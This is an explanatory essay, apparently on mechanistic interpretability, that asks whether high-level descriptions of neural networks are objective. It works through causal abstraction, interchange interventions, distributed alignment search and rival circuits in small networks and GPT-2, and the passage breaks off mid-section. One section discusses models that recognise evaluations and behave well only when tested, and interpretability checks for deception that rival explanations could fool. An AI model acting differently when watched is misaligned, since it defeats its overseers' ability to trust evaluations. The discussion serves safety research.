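# When a high-level description of a neural network is objective rather than an arbitrary choice

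## Networks, their descriptions, and what "objective" could mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers that training has adjusted, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Anyone with access to a trained network can describe it number by number. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, want a shorter description that presents the network as carrying out steps on meaningful quantities. Often several such descriptions fit the same network. Whether one of them can be the objectively correct one, or the choice is up to the person describing the network, is partly an experimental question. It is also partly a question in the philosophy of science, where people have long argued over how biology or psychology relates to physics.

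### What a trained network is

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. The input list might encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. Each layer is made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule, commonly "replace anything negative with zero". With this rule, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 computes 2×3 − 1×4 = 2 and passes on 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and it passes on 0. The values that neurons pass on are called activations. They depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

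Training starts from random weights, written together as θ. A loss function L measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, using a small step size η: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). Nobody decides what any particular weight should do, which is why people call networks black boxes, a slightly misleading term. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experimenter can record every weight and every activation, so the obstacle to understanding a network is its complexity, not a lack of access to its parts.

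Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use a kind of network called a transformer. It works on tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position, the residual stream. Every layer adds something to this list. Its attention heads carry information between positions: a head computes how much weight each position should give to the others and adds in a correspondingly weighted mix of what it finds there. A block of ordinary neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then processes each position separately. If h is the stream before a layer and h′ the stream after it, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

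h′ = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)).

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that because layers only add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's original encoding plus everything that heads and MLPs have contributed so far. A researcher can therefore isolate what one head contributed, and can also intervene, which means setting that contribution to a chosen value and letting the rest of the network run.

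The low-level description of a neural network consists of its weights, its activations and the arithmetic that links them. This description is complete, and in a sense it explains every output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that a full trace of the calculation amounts to a formal proof that a given input leads to a given output. For a large model, the proof would contain billions of multiplications, and a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

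### Features, circuits and algorithms

A high-level description uses fewer and coarser variables. It comes with a mapping, which is a rule for reading each variable's value off the network's activations.

The variables are usually called features. Single neurons often respond to several things that look unrelated, so many researchers look instead for directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Barez and colleagues count a geometric structure in the activations as a feature for a concept if its activity both predicts the concept and causally influences the associated behaviour. They caution that a direction that makes a model refuse more or fewer requests may be only one of several structures in the model that bear on refusal. The word "feature" is also ambiguous between two things, and researchers can agree on one while disagreeing on the other. In *Mechanistic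 Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) call these the vehicle, which is the direction or neuron inside the network, and the content, which is what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

A circuit is a part of the network's graph of components and connections that suffices for some behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces several circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic. The model answers "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".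 An algorithm is the procedure one could write down from these findings, which here is to find the state and then look up its capital.

Such a result depends on many human choices. The Anthropic team first trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features, then pruned the resulting graph and grouped related features by hand. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the Dallas case they also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so "find the state, then its capital" is at best a partial description of what the model does.

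### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr, who worked on vision, offered the standard way of sorting explanations like these. He distinguished three levels, which a supermarket cash register illustrates. The computational level covers what the register computes and why. It adds, because shoppers expect the total not to depend on the order in which they unload the basket, and expect an empty basket to cost nothing. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what algorithm it uses to add them. It might work through decimal digits from the right and carry, or it might use binary. The implementation level covers the hardware, which might be toothed wheels or transistors. An answer at one level only partly determines the answers at the others, since wheels and transistors can run the same algorithm and different algorithms can compute the same sum.

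Marr's 1976 working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* listed four "nearly independent" levels rather than three, with a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms. But the three-level version lasted, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to sort current research on explaining these models. For a neural network, Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them at the implementation level, about which, formally speaking, there is almost nothing left to learn. Interpretability researchers want to understand the other two levels, the computational and the algorithmic.

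Distinguishing the levels removes some apparent conflicts between descriptions. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a system of symbolic rules can correctly state the problem a network solves even though the network's mechanism only approximates those rules. A description that uses the rules and one that uses the approximating mechanism may then both be right, since the first is about what the network computes and the second is about how. The difficult disputes are between two descriptions at the algorithmic level.

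### Two algorithms for one network

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They traced two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other handles only the last digits, adding 6 and 9 to get a sum that ends in 5. Together these yield 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

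Both accounts predict 95, and they agree on every sum the model gets right, so those answers cannot distinguish them. We have to look inside the model, and some of the evidence found there fits both accounts. In another prompt, the model had to supply the year of a journal volume, which it did by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence for the last-digit step, but not against the schoolbook method, which also has a last-digit step and would carry a 1 in either case. The evidence against the schoolbook method is the rough path, which that method does not include.

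Even a thorough look inside a network might not always settle the matter. A made-up network, small enough to know completely, shows why. It takes three non-negative whole numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Three hidden neurons each copy a different number, and an output neuron adds the copies. Given 2, 3 and 4, it outputs 9.

Anna says the network first adds *a* and *b* and then adds *c*. Her mapping reads the intermediate sum off the first two hidden neurons. It involves a coarse-graining, which groups many low-level states into one high-level state: the activations (2, 3), (1, 4) and (0, 5) all count as "5". Ben says the same network first adds *b* and *c*, and he reads his intermediate sum off the last two hidden neurons. Both descriptions predict every output, and both also predict the effects of interventions. If someone overwrites the first two hidden neurons with 10 and 20, Anna expects 30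 + 4 = 34, and the network gives 34. If someone overwrites the last two with 20 and 30, Ben expects 2 + 50 = 52, and the network gives 52. Each description is therefore what researchers call a causal abstraction of the network, a high-level model that predicts the effects of matching interventions on the low-level system. Yet on the input 2, 3, 4, Anna says the intermediate result was 5 and Ben says it was 7. A third person, Carla, thinks the network adds all three numbers at once and has no intermediate result.

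None of the three is wrong about any weight or activation, but they differ on which quantities the network computes on the way to its answer. The problem is that several high-level descriptions can fit all the low-level facts and the experiments run so far, yet differ on which steps the network takes.

Real cases are messier. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining elements the way one combines rotations and reflections of a square. One team explained the learned algorithm using one branch of mathematics, a second team called that account incomplete and proposed another, and a third team found both accounts inadequate and proposed a framework that included both.

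### What "objective" can mean

A description of a network is objective if facts about the network, rather than the describer's taste, determine it once the question is fixed. The question must be fixed because people ask different ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and goals. They cite a maxim that nobody interprets a network as such, only a network at a given scale of precision. Someone who wants to change a model's tone slightly and someone who wants a guarantee about its behaviour can properly accept different answers. These differences are compatible with objectivity, like those between a hiker's map and a pilot's map of the same area. Objectivity is in doubt when two people ask the same question at the same precision and still have different answers.

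In the most demanding sense, a description is objective only if it is the one correct description. The number of coins in a jar is objective in this sense, because only one count is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold a similar view about networks. They think each trained network has a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and that a human explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this account step by step. They adapt an argument for scientific realism, that it would be a miracle if a theory far from the truth kept making successful new predictions. In their version, it would be a miracle if an explanation predicted the activations at every layer and held up under intervention but still missed what the network was doing.

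This gives us reason to think that a successful explanation captures something real about the network, but much less reason to think that only one explanation can succeed. Anna's and Ben's explanations both do well when tested by intervention. Carla's matches the activations better than either, because it keeps all three hidden values while theirs each merge two. But if more detail always made an explanation better, the best explanation of any network would be the complete trace of its arithmetic, which nobody finds illuminating. We therefore need a further rule about how much detail an explanation may drop, and that rule wouldn't decide between Anna's and Ben's, because they drop equal amounts.

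In a weaker sense, a description is objective if the facts determine it up to differences that do not matter. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers, for example, show different numbers for the same temperature. Similarly, Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in a network's residual stream favours its particular axes, so one can rotate the whole coordinate system, adjust the weights to compensate and preserve the computation. Two descriptions that differ only by such a rotation are equivalent. This does not hold for the hidden neurons of an MLP, because the rule "replace anything negative with zero" applies to each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result. Which differences are harmless is therefore at least partly a fact about the network that we have to discover.

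Several descriptions could also be true without any of them being privileged. A pack of cards divides into four suits and also into thirteen ranks. Both divisions are real, and neither is a translation of the other. It makes no sense to ask which is the pack's true structure, though it would still be wrong to say that the pack has five suits. Williams and colleagues defend this kind of view against what they call the assumption of the "One True Decomposition". They observe that biologists treat the firing of a neuron as a simple activity in one mechanism and then explain that activity by a further mechanism of ion channels, and that neither level is more real. On their view, if a method splits a network into more or fewer features depending on its settings, this need not mean that something has gone wrong.

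The biological example supports less than it may seem to, because ion channels are parts of neurons and a biologist can easily accept descriptions of both. Anna's sum and Ben's sum are rival descriptions at the same level. Accepting both requires the stronger idea, which Williams and colleagues also endorse, that good models of one system may divide it into parts that don't line up.

All three senses differ from the view that the choice of description is only a matter of convenience. Constellations are a familiar example of such a choice. Different peoples have joined the same stars into different figures, which help people find their way, but nothing about the stars makes any figure a unit. On this view, a high-level description of a network may predict accurately, but its variables are the describer's own grouping. This is easy to confuse with the case of the pack of cards, because in both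 cases a person's purposes decide which description to use. The difference is that the suits are printed on the cards, so a description by suit is true because of the cards themselves.

Anna's and Ben's accounts of the made-up network can still be interpreted in three ways. They may describe the same addition with the brackets moved, which would make their difference harmless. Both intermediate sums may be real quantities in the network, since one can read each off the activations and change the output by changing it. Or the network may contain only three copied numbers and a total, and the intermediate sums are groupings that Anna and Ben chose. Barez and colleagues list the general question, whether researchers should expect a unique mechanistic description at all, among the open problems of their field.

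### Why the answer matters

Someone who only wants to predict what a network will do on familiar inputs can use either of two equally accurate descriptions. People who judge whether a model is safe usually also want to know about the quantities it computes along the way, such as whether it works out that it is being tested, or whether a plan to deceive is part of how it produces a polite answer. Anna and Ben disagree about one of these intermediate quantities, since Ben says the network computes *b* + *c* at some point and Anna says it never does.

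Such questions already arise in practice. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda singles out the Anthropic interpretability team's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as influential. That work accompanied the company's tests for misaligned behaviour. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it matters because a model might behave well for that reason alone. An investigator who looks for it inside the model treats "this is a test" as one of the model's variables. If every adequate description of the model contains that variable, perhaps under another name or in other coordinates, the investigator can ask how much of the good behaviour depends on it. But if some equally adequate description leaves it out, the verdict on the model may depend on which description the investigator found first.

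Barez and colleagues count false confidence among the main risks of interpretability. One source is partial coverage. In their hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception. Examining more of the model can reduce that risk. They also warn that competing explanations can fit every available observation even after extensive reverse engineering, and more work of the same kind may not help with this. A safety team in that position has to know whether its rival descriptions are equivalent, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If they are, it can use any of them. Otherwise, it should check its verdict against each one before relying on it.

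## Stating a description precisely enough to test it

Nobody can test the statement that a network "first checks whether each pair of objects matches" until its author specifies four things: the behaviour (which inputs and outputs the statement covers), the algorithm (including the steps other than the checks), the mapping (where in the network to look for the result of each check), and the permitted interventions (the changes to the network whose effects the statement should predict). Anna specified all four in her account of the adding network.

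### A same-or-different network built by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a network small enough to work through by hand. The network performs a task from psychology in which someone sees two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. Two squares followed by two circles get a "yes", as do a square and a circle followed by a star and a triangle. Two squares followed by a star and a triangle get a "no". Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, but pigeons have not been shown to.

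In the simplest version, each object is a 0 or a 1. The obvious algorithm takes four inputs, A1 to A4. It sets a variable B1 to 1 if A1 equals A2 and to 0 otherwise, and sets B2 the same way from A3 and A4. The answer C is 1 ("yes") if B1 equals B2, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output neuron. These are its weights:

```
W1 =   1  -1   0   0     W2 =   1  -1   1   0     W3 =   1
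      -1   1   0   0            1  -1   1   0            1
       0   0   1  -1           -1   1   0   1           -0.99
       0   0  -1   1           -1   1   0   1           -0.99
```

The number in row 2, column 3 of a matrix is the weight from the second neuron of one layer to the third neuron of the next. Every neuron after the inputs replaces a negative sum with zero. An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no".

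In the input (1, 0, 1, 0), for example, neither pair matches. The first hidden neuron computes 1 − 0 = 1. The second computes 0 − 1 = −1 and outputs 0. The other two do the same for the second pair, so the first hidden layer holds (1, 0, 1, 0). In general, the outputs of its first two neurons add up to 0 if the first pair matches and to 1 if it doesn't.

In the second hidden layer, the first neuron computes 1 + 0 − 1 − 0 = 0, and the second, with all the signs reversed, also gets 0. The third sums the first pair's neurons to get 1, and the fourth does the same for the second pair, so the layer's values are (0, 0, 1, 1). The output neuron computes 0 + 0 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 and outputs 0, which means "yes". The algorithm sets B1 and B2 to 0 and, because they are equal, also outputs "yes".

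If the last two weights were +0.99 instead of −0.99, the output here would be 1.98, a wrong "no", and the network would fail in the same way on all four inputs in which both pairs contain different objects. An earlier version of the network, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) built for three shapes in *Causal Abstraction*, also subtracts these terms. With only 0s and 1s, weights of zero would work just as well, but the subtraction is useful when there are more kinds of object. If the codes are 0, 1 and 2, the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2) both contain different objects, but the gaps between their codes are unequal. Without the subtraction, the network would give the output for one "same" pair and one "different" pair.

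### Two causal models and a translation between them

One correct answer tells us little about how the network computed it, since many procedures would give the same answer. To compare the network's inner workings with the algorithm's, we can treat both as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a rule that computes its value from those of other variables. We run the model by applying the mechanisms in order, starting from the inputs. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we set B2 to 1, it no longer depends on A3 and A4, but C still compares B1 with B2.

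Two translation rules connect the models. The first, τ (tau), is the mapping, which translates states. The second, ω (omega), translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. With L for the low-level model and H for the high-level one, H is an exact transformation of L if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate its final state. On the right, we translate the intervention first, apply it to the algorithm, and run the algorithm. The equation holds if both routes always lead to the same result. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so ordinary runs must agree too.

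Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) introduced this condition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* and motivated it with a medical mistake. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but their experiments gave conflicting results about whether raising it was harmful or beneficial. The total is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which is harmful, and HDL cholesterol, which is protective. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so no causal model with total cholesterol as its only cause of heart disease can satisfy the equation. Doctors may still find the total convenient to measure, but the facts rule it out as the causal variable, whereas they don't rule out any way of grouping stars into constellations.

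Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, thought that the condition was too permissive. Because ω can be chosen separately from τ, a convenient choice of ω can hide real differences between two models, as can a convenient choice of probabilities in models with chance events. They tightened the definition first so that no choice of probabilities could hide a difference, then so that τ determined ω, and then so that it covered all potential interventions rather than only a chosen list. The version they expected to be most useful is constructive abstraction, which divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, and computes each high-level variable from its own group. The form that researchers apply to neural networks also allows some low-level variables to belong to no group.

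For the same-or-different network, B1 corresponds to the first two neurons of the first hidden layer, B2 to the other two, and C to the output neuron. B1 and B2 are each 1 if their two neurons hold equal values and 0 otherwise. No high-level variable corresponds to the second hidden layer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any mapping of this kind amounts to three operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values. This mapping drops the second hidden layer, merges the first hidden layer's neurons in pairs, and merges the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both count as "different".

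### An interchange intervention by hand

Atticus Geiger and colleagues brought these ideas to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Their main tool is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. Researchers run the network on the source and record some of its activations, then run it on the base, replacing the corresponding activations with the recorded ones.

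Let the base again be (1, 0, 1, 0) and the source be (1, 1, 0, 0). The network outputs "yes" for both, because neither pair matches in the base and both pairs match in the source. On the source, the first two hidden neurons hold (0, 0). Copying these values into the base run changes its first hidden layer from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0). The second hidden layer becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), and the output neuron computes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no".

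In the algorithm, the matching intervention copies B1 from the source, where it is 1, into the base run, where B2 is 0. The two values are unequal, so the algorithm also answers "no". This agreement is better evidence than agreement on an ordinary run, because neither input produces a "no" by itself. The network is unlikely to have answered "no" without combining something about the source's first pair with something about the base's second pair.

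The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for B1, 256 for B2, and 4,096 in which B1 and B2 come from two different sources. Testing them all is unnecessary because the network's answer depends only on the sum of the first two hidden neurons and the sum of the last two. Under these interventions, each sum is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing one. The algorithm therefore agrees with the network in every case, so it is a constructive abstraction of the network on these inputs.

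### Leaving out the behaviour, the algorithm or the interventions

The description has to include the words "on these inputs". Suppose someone codes stars, squares and circles as 0, 1 and 300. A star and a square followed by a star and a circle should get a "yes", since neither pair matches. But the differences within the pairs are 1 and 300, so the output neuron computes 299 − 0.99 × 301 = 1.01, which means "no". The same algorithm with the same mapping therefore describes the network correctly when the objects are coded 0 and 1, but not when they are coded 0, 1 and 300. Two people who disagree about whether the network "compares pairs" may both be right if they haven't said which inputs they mean.

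An incompletely stated algorithm causes a different problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the task, in which the variable D1 records whether the first pair matches, D2 computes the entire answer directly from the four inputs, and C copies D2. Both circuits compute whether the first pair matches, but changing that variable changes the answer only in the original algorithm, because nothing in the second circuit uses D1. The interchange intervention above can distinguish the two only if each theorist has said what happens to the variable afterwards.

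The choice of interventions matters even in the hand-built network. Suppose we run it on (1, 1, 0, 0) and set the first two hidden neurons to 1 each. They are equal, so the mapping gives B1 = 1 and the algorithm's answer is "yes". But the network adds the two values, which gives an output of 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and its answer is "no". No input puts the neurons in that state, since x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 can't both be positive. The description still holds if we permit only interchange interventions, which copy values that occur on real inputs, but then it doesn't cover states that the network never reaches by itself.

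Beckers and Halpern give an example in which an intervention has no high-level translation. Ninety-nine people vote on a proposal after a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. The high-level model replaces the voters with the vote totals of three groups of 33. This works well for someone who can only choose which advertisements to run. But if someone forces the third voter to vote in favour, there is no obvious matching change to the group's total, because the other 32 votes can still vary. The model's intended use partly determines which interventions to allow, but not whether the description predicts their effects.

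### Variables that do not sit in separate neurons

In the hand-built network each variable has neurons of its own. Trained networks are rarely so orderly, and it is then easy to blame the algorithm for a badly chosen mapping. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that computes "x1 and x2", where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons, with rounded weights, are

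h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2 and h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2.

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero, and it is correct on all four inputs. The proposed algorithm copies each input and then combines the copies.

Suppose the mapping assigns the first copy to h1 and the second to h2. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, replace the base's first copy with the source's. Both copies are now true, so the algorithm answers "true". In the network, h1 takes the source's value of 0.60 while h2 keeps the base's 0.94. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false". The two answers differ, so on this evidence the algorithm is wrong.

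The weights, however, only rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the pair (h1, h2) back by 20 degrees, we recover exactly x1 and x2. We can exchange x1 instead and then rotate the result forward again. This gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, and a total of 0.08, so the network outputs "true". We have changed only the mapping between the network and the algorithm, so the claim "this network keeps its inputs separate" is neither true nor false until someone specifies a mapping.

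Turning the axes is a translation, a one-to-one redescription of the network's states that lets us recover the original numbers. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation. They call this abstraction-under-translation, and it always depends on which translations we allow. A rotation is a modest translation, but the second circuit for the same-or-different task needs a stranger one. We can translate that circuit into the original algorithm by keeping D1 as B1 and defining B2 as 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal. But setting B1 to 1 then requires setting D1 to 1 and also rewiring D2 so that it checks only the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that many people would deny that this circuit runs the original algorithm. They also discuss a theorem showing that if we allow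 every translation, every algorithm fits almost any network that solves the same task.

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) bring exact, constructive and translated abstraction into one mathematical framework, but they report that researchers have no consensus on which version suits which situation. Anyone who claims that an algorithm "is a causal abstraction" of a network therefore has to say which version they mean.

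### Interchange intervention accuracy

Most trained networks can't be expected to match an algorithm exactly, so researchers measure how often the match holds. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The measure goes back to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which used interchange interventions to train networks to have a chosen structure. The hand-built network scores 1 on inputs of 0s and 1s. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, a worthless description scores about 0.5, so 0.6 is a poor result. If the base and the source are always the same input, the exchange changes nothing, and IIA measures only how often the outputs agree on ordinary runs.

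### Finding a rotation by gradient descent

Nobody can guess the right rotation for a layer with hundreds of neurons, so Geiger and colleagues find it by training, with a method they call distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher first picks an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of rotated coordinates for each variable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order of work "what-then-where" because the researcher chooses the algorithm before searching for its location.

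The search adjusts a rotation matrix R. For each base and source, it multiplies both sets of activations by R, replaces the coordinates that belong to the chosen variable, and multiplies the result by the inverse of R to get back to neurons:

h_new = R⁻¹(keep(R h_base) + take(R h_source)).

Here "take" retains the variable's coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and "keep" does the opposite. The network then continues running from h_new. The loss is the distance between the network's output and the algorithm's answer after the matching exchange. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training networks, changes R to lower the loss, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay frozen.

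Geiger and colleagues tried this on networks they had trained, not built, to do the same-or-different task, using random lists of numbers as the objects. For the algorithm that compares each pair, the search found a rotation of the first hidden layer with an IIA of 1.00. The best score for groups of whole neurons was 0.60, so without rotations they would have rejected an algorithm that fits perfectly. By the third hidden layer, every mapping scored about 0.5, so the description must specify a place in the network as well as an algorithm.

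They also tested two other algorithms that solve the task. One stores the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the last step. It never scored above 0.55. The other records only whether the first pair matches. It scored up to 0.99, as expected, because it is the successful algorithm with one variable left out. The method can therefore reject an algorithm that always answers correctly but misdescribes the network, and it can accept two descriptions with different levels of detail.

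Two further results limit what a high score proves. First, the search was run on networks with random weights, which did no better than chance on the task. It could not raise the IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was far larger than the input, because a layer that large contains so many accidental structures. Second, the search was run on BERT, an early transformer language model, after training on whether one sentence follows from another. It found a perfect match for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". But a second search inside the same coordinates split them almost perfectly into the identities of the two words (an IIA of up to 0.98), so they stored the two words rather than a judgement about them. The same check on the same-or-different networks found no such split, which makes it more plausible that those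 networks store the comparison itself.

Researchers originally chose the number of coordinates per variable by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made this choice part of the search by learning how much of each rotated coordinate to exchange, and applied the method to the language model Alpaca. Some coordinates usually belong to no variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the activity in these coordinates as having no effect on the behaviour. This is also a claim about the network, but ordinary IIA does not test it.

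*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) points out that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares only final outputs, so a description can score perfectly even when its intermediate variables are wrong. The researchers set up six pairs of models, each with one valid high-level description and one that they had subtly broken. IIA distinguished the valid description from the broken one in two of the six pairs. Their own measure, which also compares intermediate variables and overwrites the unmapped ones with noise, succeeded in all six, but missed two without the noise.

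Even this test requires stating the mapping carefully. In the hand-built network, no high-level variable is mapped to the second hidden layer, but the answer has to pass through it. Adding noise there would change the output and count against an algorithm that fits the network exactly. Assigning that layer's four neurons to C, along with the output neuron, avoids this problem. The only unmapped neurons are then those the description treats as irrelevant.

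## Searching for rivals that fit equally well

Anna's and Ben's accounts of the adding network both predicted the effects of interventions. The only way to find out whether a trained network allows such rivals is to look for them. A rival has to describe the same behaviour and meet the same criteria. If no incompatible description does both, the original is identifiable, a term interpretability researchers borrowed from statistics.

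### Listing the explanations of a small network

Language models are far too large for anyone to check every candidate, so Maxime Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check them all. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it on XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

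They searched in two directions. Starting from the circuit, they extracted every subgraph of the network and ran each one alone. If a subgraph still computed XOR without error, they tried to interpret each of its neurons as a logic gate by picking a threshold and counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. Starting from the algorithm, they wrote a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

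Both search directions found many explanations. The network contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each could be read consistently as a set of gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of about 45,500 readings. In the other direction, the researchers tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each formula. That count excludes mappings that were just narrower versions of others.

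A circuit from another XOR network, for which the researchers list all 24 readings, shows how readings can conflict. One of its neurons is least active when both inputs are 1, more active when both are 0, and most active when the inputs differ. With a threshold of 0.777, the neuron computes "not both", but with a threshold of 0.987, it computes XOR, and the output neuron can pass the result on. The two readings place the XOR computation in different parts of the circuit, and both are compatible with the circuit's ordinary behaviour.

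Many of the 24 readings differ by less than that, because they contain only six different choices of thresholds and the remaining differences concern situations that never arise. For instance, one neuron in the first hidden layer computes "not both" and another computes "neither". Whenever "neither" is 1, "not both" is also 1, so the next layer never receives a 0 for "not both" with a 1 for "neither". Ordinary runs therefore can't show whether a gate there computes "or" or just copies "not both". An interchange intervention could create the missing combination. The circuit-first search doesn't use interventions, so the enormous number of readings it finds have passed only a rather weak test.

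The algorithm-first search does use them, and far fewer candidates fit. Across small networks that had each learned one logic gate, it found on average 2.7 algorithms with 2.8 mappings each, against about 52 circuits with 2,270 readings each. These averages measure two ways an explanation can fail to be unique: several algorithms may fit the network, or one algorithm may fit in several places. In the network with the 24 readings, four of 56 candidate formulas fitted, in twelve mappings. Two of the four are the same calculation in the same neurons, with 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate steps. The other two are related in the same way, and differ from the first pair only by a redundant step. The twelve mappings therefore describe nearly the same algorithm but differ on where its steps are located, since the step "A or B" fits equally well in either of two neurons.

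### Larger networks, more tasks and sparser circuits

The number of explanations rises steeply with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that left out less than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

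Training on more tasks had the opposite effect. The number of explanations per gate fell as networks learned more gates in parallel, up to four gates, and didn't change significantly after that. A network with limited capacity probably has to use the same neurons for several tasks, which leaves fewer idle parts that could support a rival explanation. Language models are very large but also perform a very wide range of tasks, and experiments on toy networks can't show which effect is stronger in them.

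The researchers also tested a somewhat more realistic network, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. It takes in 784 pixels and has two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and an output. They searched only the small final part and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any circuit for the whole network has to end with one of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209. Realistic data evidently don't remove the problem, but the result is weaker evidence about larger networks because the part they searched is still toy-sized.

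Preferring the sparsest circuit, the one with the fewest parts, didn't single out one explanation in the experiments. The circuit with 24 readings was among the twelve sparsest of the 59 in its network, so choosing a circuit by size leaves the choice of algorithm open. The researchers also point out that a difference of one neuron seems a poor reason to discard an otherwise very different explanation.

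### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Much of the evidence from language models comes from one task, indirect object identification, in one model, OpenAI's GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers commonly call such a set of components *the* circuit for the task, as if there were only one.

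Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, set out to find others. They describe GPT-2 small as a graph of about 32,500 edges, each of which carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. Their search gives every edge e an adjustable score l_e, which the function σ turns into a number between 0 and 1, roughly the probability of keeping the edge. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the kept edges do the task accurately, are few in number, and leave the discarded edges unable to do it. Once a search has produced a set of edges R, the next search adds an overlap penalty to the loss:

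L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_{e in R} σ(l_e),

where |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph. Keeping any edge of R now has a cost, so the search tends to keep one only where the substitutes do worse.

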